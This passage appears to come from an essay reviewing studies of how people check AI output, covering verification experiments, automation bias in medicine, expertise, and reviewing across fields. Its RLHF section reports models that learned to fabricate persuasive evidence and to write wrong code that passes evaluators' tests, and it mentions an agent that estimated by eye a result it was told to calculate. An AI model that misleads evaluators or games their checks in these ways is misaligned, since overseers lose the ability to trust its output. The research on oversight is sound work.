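People had better conditions in the search experiment. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI tools. Half of the freelancers also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

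People with the list got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. The two groups together spent about 1,700 hours on research, and on average they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. The list may have failed partly because it wasn't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help a non-expert.

After researching the model's answer, participants were on average more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned a $15 bonus for almost every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This mistake would be easy to make with a long answer. For example, an argument about a contract might state four rules of law correctly but apply the wrong one, and a checker who looked up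 the rules would find that all four are real.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A non-expert researching a hard legal question might find pages that seem to support the wrong answer, whether or not an AI system suggested it first. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI output, and they also averaged 73%. If reading the model's answer had been the main obstacle, one might expect them to have done better, although they also lacked the benefit of its right answers. The group was tiny and its members varied a lot. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, scoring 90% and 88%, while another scored 50%.

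These results are less hopeful than those of Bowman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that, on factual questions, people who sent the chatbot more than one message were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. This strategy works well as long as people can answer some questions that the chatbot can't, but it doesn't involve detecting the chatbot's errors, and it stops helping once the chatbot can answer every question they can.

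*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry on 122 questions where the AI model's confidence was low. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily have been chance.

### Training on human approval

The errors in these experiments were hard to spot because the subject matter was difficult. Training could make errors even harder to spot, since RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. The experiment used small models that are long out of date, and later work has cast doubt on part of its conclusion.

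Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

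| Task | False acceptance before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The largest rise on the reading task was 24.1 percentage points, and the rise for programs was 18.3. Overall approval also rose by between 6 and 14 points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540).

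On the reading task, the models invented evidence before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the fake evidence was more convincing and included statistics that evaluators gave as their reason for agreeing.

With the programs, evaluators instead missed errors because the model had learned to pass the kind of simple tests they wrote. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 such tests per program, so the researchers approximated that check in training by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. Training then produced wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the untrained model's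 program for the same problem passed 58% but often failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut each story so short that, according to their check with GPT-4o, about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could only reward an argument for sounding right. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

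They then reran the setting with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to about 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at around 50%. They didn't rerun the other reading setting or the programming task, where they found milder problems. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The first author of the original paper replied that withholding the full story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either, though the paper hadn't mentioned this.

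The critique mostly undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models by accident. A developer who gives the model the information it needs may well get a more accurate model instead. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They also did not rerun the human study, so its measurements are still evidence about human checkers. In that study, experienced readers who had the passage accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were consistent and came with plausible evidence. The time limit probably matters a lot, because three minutes is not enough to read a passage of several thousand words.

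### Accepting or rejecting the work

A checker who notices something odd still has to decide whether it is bad enough to reject the work. A stricter checker catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The prevalence effect operates partly through this decision. If 99% of programs are fine, someone who accepts every doubtful program will nearly always be right, but will also let through most of the bugs that raised doubts.

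Asking several people to vote may not help. If three checkers each catch a share c of the errors, independently of each other, a majority vote catches

**c³ + 3c²(1 − c)**

If three people check independently and each has a 70% chance of catching an error, a majority vote catches it 78% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the vote catches it only 35% of the time, which is worse than one person working alone. Epping and colleagues saw the same effect when students checked blood cells for cancer. In most conditions, a majority of seven students made fewer errors than a student working alone. But when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, which led the average student to miss more than half of them, the majority missed even more.

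A group can instead reject work if any member objects. Three independent checkers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 78%. But if each wrongly objects to 10% of correct work, the group would reject 27% of it. The gain in errors caught would be smaller in practice, because an argument that convinces one checker will often convince the others.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, in which some workers gave a probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. This reduced the number of cancerous cells that were missed. Correcting the combined probabilities for people's tendency to underestimate rare cases improved the results further. A probability preserves doubt that is too weak to change a vote. If three reviewers each think there is a 40% chance that a report is wrong, they will all vote to accept it, and anyone who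 sees only the votes will think they had no doubts.

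## How the checker's expertise changes what is caught

Combining reviewers' doubts helps only if at least one reviewer has a doubt, which depends partly on what the reviewers know about the subject.

### What an expert brings to a check

ReplicationBench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published astrophysics papers. In *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025), the project's manager quotes experts who volunteered to read some of the agents' work. One agent had to fit a model to emission lines, the bright peaks that particular elements produce in a spectrum of light. It chose a range of wavelengths that left out some of the lines, so its goodness-of-fit score didn't show how well the model fitted them. A layperson would have seen only a fit with a score, but the expert knew which lines the range should have included and so could notice that some were missing.

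Experts also know how this kind of work tends to go wrong. The same reviewer saw that the agent had not resampled the spectrum before passing it to a standard software library, a step that someone who has used the library knows to check.

Knowing roughly how large a number should be also helps a checker catch errors. A manager who has paid retention bonuses knows that most go to people who would have stayed anyway, so the cost for each additional nurse kept should be higher than the bonus itself. The faulty spreadsheet's figure of $10,000 for each nurse kept is no more than the bonus, so it looks wrong to that manager before anyone checks a formula.

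Finally, an expert often knows what would settle a doubt. A tax adviser can go straight to the rule that decides a question, while a novice might read twenty web pages that all seem relevant.

### When the AI system is wrong

Most controlled comparisons of novices and experts come from medicine, where researchers can attach false AI advice to a case and see who follows it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

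In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which either matched or contradicted the opinion of two specialists.

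| | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Same scans, with a false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Breast cases managed correctly, AI right | 77.3% | – | 90.7% |
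| Breast cases managed correctly, AI wrong | 45.3% | – | 89.3% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate on mammograms when the AI was right. A hospital that tested its staff only with good AI advice might conclude that experience made no difference. When the AI was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got over half of the ratings wrong. (The catch rates may be somewhat higher than these figures, since a radiologist could reject the AI's rating and then choose a different wrong one.)

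The mammography experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion, but the brain-scan experiment can. Without AI, all three groups rated about the same share of the scans unremarkable. The false findings then changed many of the inexperienced readers' ratings but had no overall effect on those of the most experienced. So the inexperienced readers were abandoning judgements they would have made correctly on their own. This result needs repeating because each group had only three readers, but it suggests that experience helps partly by giving readers the confidence to disagree. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment typically rated the AI's accuracy nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten.

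Advanced trainees also trusted the AI's wrong risk estimates less, typically rating their confidence in them at one out of five, compared with three for early-stage trainees. On cancerous cases, wrong estimates cut the early-stage group's share of correct decisions from 92% to 48%. The trainees worked from written cases, though, so the study doesn't show how well either group would have read the images.

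Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested people with a much wider range of expertise. They asked 623 members of the public to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten. When a language model explained the AI's opinion in words, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on photographs where the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points where it was wrong. When the AI's opinion came without an explanation, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The explanations made people follow the AI more but did not help them tell when it was right.

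Following the advice was still a good policy on average. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, advice with explanations would help them overall as long as it was right more than about 61% of the time.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong AI advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose, since only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were right without AI. Comparing the doctors with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. After adjusting for other differences, the share of people who were right only when the AI was right was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 13 points.

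The doctors were also less resistant when they saw the AI's advice before answering. With language-model explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher among doctors who saw its answer first. Xu's explanation, in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that a clinician normally has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. A doctor who sees the answer first may be in much the same position as the non-expert. As an easy precaution, checkers can write down their own answer, or at least a rough expectation, before they look at the AI's.

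Experts can also err by rejecting good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently either failed to get its best answers or didn't accept them.

### Knowing AI and knowing the subject

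Employers often respond to these problems by training staff in how AI systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course of this kind, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

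Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered the score on each affected case by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent the harm.

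The manager of ReplicationBench, who has published in astrophysics and spent months watching AI agents work, describes the same limit from the checker's side. Reading an agent's reasoning and code comments often catches the most obvious departures from the instructions, because they tend to be stated openly there. One agent, for example, wrote that it had "estimated via visual inspection" a result that it was supposed to calculate. But plenty of other errors, the manager writes, "fly completely over my head". These impressions of 2025 models, which are not measurements, suggest that familiarity with AI helps people catch an agent taking shortcuts, but that only knowledge of the subject will reveal a wrong step that the agent confidently presents as correct.

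*candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* also proposes measuring this by giving the same faulty transcripts to laypeople, astrophysicists from other subfields and astrophysicists from the exact subfield, then comparing how many errors each group finds. The astrophysicists from other subfields would be an especially informative group, because someone who checks work across several fields has, at best, expertise in a neighbouring area for most of it.

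### What students report about their own checking

Two 2026 studies asked students how they check AI output. Both rest on self-report, and neither compared the students' verdicts with ground truth.

Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed journals that 145 first-year software engineering students in Sydney kept about their use of AI. Across 962 exchanges, the students rated 82.2% of the outputs perfect, 17.3% slightly flawed and 0.5% seriously wrong. They described stepping in 172 times, usually by editing the output or changing the prompt. In 74.4% of these cases, the problem was that the output didn't suit the task, perhaps because it was too generic or too complicated. Only 16.9% (29 cases, or 3% of all outputs) involved an error.

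The AI may have made few errors, or the students may have missed many of them. The course was mostly about design, where less can be plainly wrong. Students also had to write an extra explanation whenever they rated an output less than perfect, which gave them a reason to be generous. Still, one would expect this pattern from people who know their own project better than the subject. A student can see that a suggestion doesn't fit the app they are designing without being able to tell whether a technical claim is true. The students were also more confident in their evaluations when they rated an output perfect, but this isn't reassuring, because a novice who misses an error has no reason to feel unsure.

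Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, surveyed 313 university students in China and interviewed 18. In the survey, 91.6% said they verify AI output, but 74.4% said they had become better at judging its accuracy. One interviewee had accepted a wrong answer on an unfamiliar topic in tax law, and concluded that judging AI output depends on understanding the field. Another looked up data and citations in authoritative sources but still said, "my judgment is not yet that strong".

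Some of the interviewees' checks need hardly any expertise. One student asks for a link to every paper and confirms that the paper exists, and another counts things again by hand. The student with the tax question had no such simple check, or at least didn't know of one.

### When it makes sense to defer

Philosophers have long discussed what someone in that student's position should believe. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to accept a claim without having the evidence for it, or even being able to understand that evidence. He held that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too.

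Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would have fewer and cruder beliefs, so Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. This goes against an older view, usually associated with John Locke, that borrowed opinions are not knowledge.

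Deferring to an AI system can be rational in the same way, even for specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the paper's counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better on this test by copying all its answers.

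Hardwig's principle is vulnerable because it depends on B really having the reasons. In Newfoundland, a minister could rely on Deloitte, and Deloitte's plan relied on a paper about rural nurses, but nobody had done the study. Each step looked like sensible reliance on someone better informed. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes a similar point about clinicians who give an AI system's judgement more weight than their own. Whether this is appropriate depends on the quality of the recommendation and on the clinician's grounds for accepting it.

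### How a novice can choose whom to trust

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman considered how a novice could decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without knowing enough to judge the dispute directly. Somebody who knows little about tax law and gets different answers from two AI systems is in the same position. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their competence, their interests, and their track records.

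Even if novices cannot follow the arguments, Goldman thought they could sometimes tell which expert was doing better in a debate, for example if one answered every objection and the other ignored them. Goldman also recognised that a smooth performance may show only that someone is a good debater. Fluency is even weaker evidence from a language model, which can write a fluent argument for either side. The members of the public who judged moles found the model's explanations persuasive even when dermatologists had rated them poor.

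Cited sources are more useful than fluency, but they can mislead experts as well as novices. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors who rated its sources thought at least one supported the answer, and on 65.8% of the others. In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers came with convincing sources, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Chanda and colleagues suspect that a source on the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without containing evidence that it is correct.

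Agreement between sources adds evidence only to the extent that they judge independently. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Their agreement adds nothing, because they would agree even if the guru were wrong. One student Fan and Liu interviewed treated agreement between AI responses as a form of checking, but how well this works depends on how often the responses share errors. Suppose that two systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. An answer they agree on is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, 86% if the second system repeats 60% of the first one's errors, and 80% if one copies the other. AI models learn from overlapping data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and errors in two responses from the same model are even less likely to be. Disagreement is more useful to a novice, because it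 shows for certain that at least one answer is wrong.

The nearest thing an AI system has to a credential is a score on an exam or benchmark. People who pass a medical exam have usually also spent years in supervised practice, but a model's score doesn't imply any such experience. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that models can do very well on board-style questions, but that this does not establish that their clinical reasoning is safe. An institution can also lend its credentials to AI-produced work, as Deloitte did for the staffing plan, but this helps only if someone at the institution has checked the work.

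An expert who gains from being believed may distort the truth. An AI model's developer has a commercial interest in people trusting the model, and training on human approval can favour answers that please over answers that are right. Goldman's novice could use a conflict of interest to choose between experts, but this is less helpful for choosing between AI models if developers have trained all of them partly on approval.

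Track records are the most promising cue. Goldman pointed out that a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. AI systems are in one respect easier to assess this way than people, because a model can be tested on thousands of questions with known answers. But a short record is weak evidence, since a system that is wrong a fifth of the time will get ten questions in a row right about one time in nine. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw ten correct answers in a row before the AI began making mistakes. A long record can also mislead if the developer has since changed the model, or if the new question is harder than the old ones. And for fuzzy tasks, there may be no observable event like an eclipse to show who was right.

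### Does using AI erode the skill of checking?

Novices can use these cues only if someone else can assess the work directly, whether by scoring a benchmark or reviewing a source. One worry is that AI will make people who can do this scarcer, because experts get out of practice or beginners never learn the skill.

The most direct evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses of skill are. In a separate randomised trial, AI assistance raised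 the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients could therefore be better off even if doctors lose some skill, as long as the AI keeps working.

AI's effect on beginners' learning seems to depend largely on how they use it. Fan and Liu summarise an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students did better on maths practice with an AI system but worse on a later exam without it. When the researchers added safeguards to support learning, most of the harm went away, though the students still did no better than those who had practised without AI. In another experiment, ChatGPT improved university students' essays without a clear effect on what they learned. By contrast, Kestin and colleagues found large learning gains from an AI tutor built for a university physics course. In medical training, warnings about premature acceptance of AI answers are common but not yet well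 supported. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes them to viewpoint and survey papers.

These experiments measured whether people could find an adenoma or solve a problem without help, not how well they could check AI output. If Osano is right that a check with no shortcut takes as much competence as the work, people who get worse at the work also get worse at such checks. But a doctor might get slower at finding adenomas while staying just as good at recognising a false one, and a person who reviews AI output all day might get better at spotting its typical errors.

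*In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes economist Christian Catalini's argument that companies that automate entry-level work may cut off the supply of people they will later need to verify AI output. Catalini also thinks beginners could gain years of experience in months by practising with AI. Both are predictions, and which one comes true probably depends on whether employers pay for practice that AI has made unnecessary in the short run.

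An employer can measure how AI affects its own staff's performance. Sánchez recommends measuring how clinicians perform both with AI and without it. The mammography experiment suggests also measuring how they perform when the AI is wrong, because the radiologists' ratings hardly differed by experience when it was right.

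## One person checking work across many domains

Someone who approves AI-produced reports may need to know several subjects, since a single report can draw on medicine, statistics, accounting and employment law, whereas a radiologist who checks AI readings of mammograms needs to know one subject well. AI widens the range of subjects one person must judge because it lets people produce work in fields they don't know and readily combines fields in one output.

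### Producing work outside one's field

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (American Association for Physician Leadership, 2026) describes an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 employees. Product managers and designers began writing code with AI. Engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting this code, coaching the colleagues who wrote it, and completing their half-finished changes.

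Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, report a similar split in office work. "Creators" use AI to write reports and proposals in fields where they lack expertise, then send them to experts for a "sanity check". A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which the expert then spends hours repairing. Tate and Yang estimate that creators used to do about 80% of the work on such a document and now do less than 20%. These figures come from an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so they are practitioners' impressions, not measurements. If they are roughly right, the reviewer is often the first reader who could recognise an error in the report.

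Some work never reaches such a reader. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, quotes a partner who used AI to contribute to a proposal in an area where they had "no deep experience or understanding". The partner thought the contribution went far beyond what many experienced people had managed. That could be true, but the partner didn't know the area well enough to judge this reliably.

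In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed 15 researchers whose projects each spanned two fields. Twelve were highly confident in their main field, but only four were highly confident in their second. They valued AI most in the second field, where they were least able to check it. A machine-learning researcher who was new to virology admitted to being "not a good verifier of the area". The study recorded whether participants found the output helpful, but not whether it was right, so it doesn't show how many errors they accepted.

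### How breadth lowers the catch rate

A simple model gives a sense of the effect. Suppose a piece of work draws on k fields, its errors are spread evenly across them, and the checker knows m of the fields. Let c_in be the checker's catch rate inside those fields and c_out the catch rate elsewhere. Then:

**catch rate = (m/k)·c_in + (1 − m/k)·c_out**

Suppose a staffing plan covers nursing, labour economics, statistics, accounting and law, with the same number of errors in each. A checker who knows one of these fields might catch 70% of the errors there and 20% of those elsewhere, or 30% overall. Knowing a second field would raise that to 40%.

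If the plan has one error in each field, and the checker catches or misses each one independently, the checker has an 88% chance of catching at least one and will probably send the plan back. But the checker finds only 1.5 of the five errors on average. If the producer corrects just those, the reviewed plan still contains an average of 3.5 errors.

Errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across fields. A producer who shares the checker's field may already have removed the errors there. If only 5% of the remaining errors were in the checker's field, the catch rate would fall to 22.5%.

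The model also treats every unfamiliar field alike, although an accountant probably knows more about statistics than about nursing. If the checker knew enough about two of the four unfamiliar fields to catch 45% of the errors in them, the overall catch rate would rise from 30% to 40%. External checks that need little expertise, such as looking up a citation, would also raise the rate.

### Nearby and distant fields

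The best evidence that distance between fields matters comes from an experiment at IG, a British financial company. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, compared web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's website, with marketing specialists and with technology specialists such as software developers. Each person outlined an article and then wrote it, and the researchers randomly chose who could use the company's AI tool. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the average grades, out of five, for people who used it:

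| Group | Outline | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, the web analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists wrote about equally good outlines, although the web analysts had a clear lead without it. The marketing specialists also nearly matched the web analysts on the articles, but the technology specialists fell about half a point short. The researchers use the term "GenAI wall" for the point where AI stops closing the gap.

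Candelon and one of the researchers, Bojinov, attribute the shortfall partly to how people edited the AI's text (*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, 2026). In interviews, technology specialists described cutting promotional language and shortening the text, which often made it worse. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

These cuts were in effect false alarms, because the editors rejected good material. The breadth model leaves out false alarms, but they matter a great deal. By the first section's formula, someone who catches 20% of the errors in an unfamiliar field but also rejects 25% of the correct material makes the accepted work worse.

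The experiment is only indirect evidence about checking, because it graded finished articles and didn't count the errors people caught. It had 78 participants, only 12 of them web analysts. The grades followed a scoring chart from the company's head of research, so they partly reflect IG's preferences. The researchers designed the experiment in 2024, when AI models were far weaker, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. A better first draft would need less editing, but an editor who can't tell that it is good could still make it worse.

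### Errors that fall between fields

Giving each field to a specialist would help catch errors inside those fields, but some errors don't belong to any one field. In the model, five specialists who each check their own part would catch 70% of the errors inside their fields, compared with 30% for the lone checker.

The faulty spreadsheet for the nurses' bonuses could come from combining a correct nursing study with an accountant's correct formula. The study might report that 100 nurses received a bonus and stayed, while the formula divides the cost by the number who stayed because of the bonus. The error appears only when someone puts the study's number into the formula. To catch it, the nursing specialist has to recognise what the study counted, and the accountant has to recognise which number belongs in the formula. If each does so 70% of the time, independently, both do so 49% of the time.

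| Who checks (five fields) | Error inside one field | Error across two fields |
|---|---|---|
| One person who knows one field | 30% | 8% |
| Five specialists who always pool what they notice | 70% | 49% |
| Five specialists who pool it half the time | 70% | 25% |

(The 8% is an average over all ten pairs of fields, and assumes that the lone checker recognises a half in the known field 70% of the time and in any other field 20% of the time.)

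Independence matters less than it might seem. The 49% would rise to 70% if the specialists always noticed their halves in the same documents, and fall to 40% if their lapses overlapped as little as possible. A more doubtful assumption is that each specialist recognises their half as often as they catch an ordinary error. The study's count is accurate and the spreadsheet's formula is sound, so a specialist looking for mistakes has little reason to mention either.

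People also don't reliably combine what they know. In "hidden profile" experiments, psychologists give the members of a group different facts, and the group can identify the best choice only by combining them. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* describes a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues of 65 such studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than when every member had all the facts. According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, groups tend to stick with whatever most members preferred before the discussion. Choosing between options is different from looking for errors, but specialists who have each found nothing wrong in their own part will also start out inclined to approve.

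Some evidence suggests that AI systems make more errors when they combine different strands of work. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses data, reads scientific papers and writes up its findings. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports. Of the statements based on data analysis, 85.5% were accurate, as were 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. These percentages imply that eight of the 19 interpretive statements were wrong. Interpretive statements therefore made up 19% of the sample but accounted for 38% of the errors.

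The sample is small, and the system is now a year old. The statements also combined two kinds of evidence, which isn't the same as combining two disciplines, and interpretations are harder to score. Still, Hayati and colleagues heard a related complaint from a sociologist, who found the AI's links between cultural sociology and computing forced.

### Verification debt

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, propose a way to track what nobody has checked yet. Verification debt is the checking that somebody still has to do before others can rely on a claim, method or result. An untested idea creates no debt while everyone treats it as provisional, but it does once someone bases another claim or a decision on it. They argue that the problem is especially bad when AI output lies outside a researcher's field or combines several disciplines.

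They suggest that research teams keep a map that links each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests, and names a reviewer for every critical item. When an item lies outside the researcher's expertise, a suitable reviewer takes it over, and the project waits at a "decision gate" until the review is complete. At any gate, the person in charge must either make sure that outstanding debt is resolved or explicitly accept it.

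The paper presents an argument without data, and Celik and Al-Hashimi say that researchers still need to test the benefits. They also warn that the record of a check may hide that the check was superficial.

Another weakness of the scheme is that researchers must recognise when a check is beyond their expertise, and the paper says that important assumptions are harder to recognise in an unfamiliar field. Naming a reviewer for each item could also leave the links between items unchecked. In the nursing example, one reviewer would approve the count and another the formula, but neither might check the link between them. A team could fix this by also naming a reviewer for the link, which the map already shows.

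### What the remedies cost

A randomised trial from long before modern AI most directly supports adding specialists. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, studied 115 papers under review at a Spanish medical journal. All the papers went to two clinical reviewers, and about half also went to a statistical reviewer. Adding the statistical reviewer increased the improvement between submission and final version by 5.5 points on a scale from 36 to 180, roughly doubling the gain from clinical review alone.

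The trial also tested a cheaper alternative, sending the clinical reviewers a checklist. That added 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The reviewers didn't have to use the checklist, so a compulsory one might still help. The scale measures how well a paper reports its research, which is related to the catch rate but not the same.

Expert review takes a lot of specialists' time. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing review comments on 82 papers, nearly six hours per paper, even though they were judging the comments rather than reviewing the papers from scratch. The study also found that AI reviewers' comments overlap far more than human reviewers' do, so a panel of only AI reviewers would provide a narrower range of comments.

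Even a large panel of experts can lack the knowledge to check some work. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of specialists recheck Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, which developers use to test AI models. The teams approved 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143. They couldn't settle the other 689, some because experts disagreed and others because the teams lacked the necessary knowledge. An AI-written report could well be harder to check, since people wrote these questions and each came with a reference answer.

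Another problem with panels is that people tend to put in less effort when they share responsibility for a failure, which *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes as social loafing. Giving each specialist sole responsibility for a named part should help, but someone must also be responsible for the connections between parts. These multiply as fields are added, from ten possible pairs with five fields to 45 with ten.

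Dividing the work where fields meet can make those connections easier to check. Each part would include an exact list of what it takes from the others, with definitions and units. If the number in the spreadsheet were labeled "nurses who would have left without the bonus", the nursing specialist could see without help that 100 was wrong. In the model, this raises the chance of catching the error from 49% to 70%. But someone who understands both fields has to write the definitions, and AI output often arrives with the fields already mixed together. Division is also less useful when the connection between fields is the main point of the work, as it was for many of Hayati's researchers.

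Another option is to require producers to be competent in the field of the work they submit. A respondent quoted in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of researchers, wanted AI use limited to "people who can already perform those tasks effectively". Suppose an AI draft contains 100 errors. A competent producer who catches 70% of them passes on 30, and a reviewer who catches 70% of those lets nine through. A producer from another field who catches 20% passes on 80, and the same reviewer lets 24 through. The real difference is probably smaller, because errors that a competent producer misses will be harder for the reviewer to spot.

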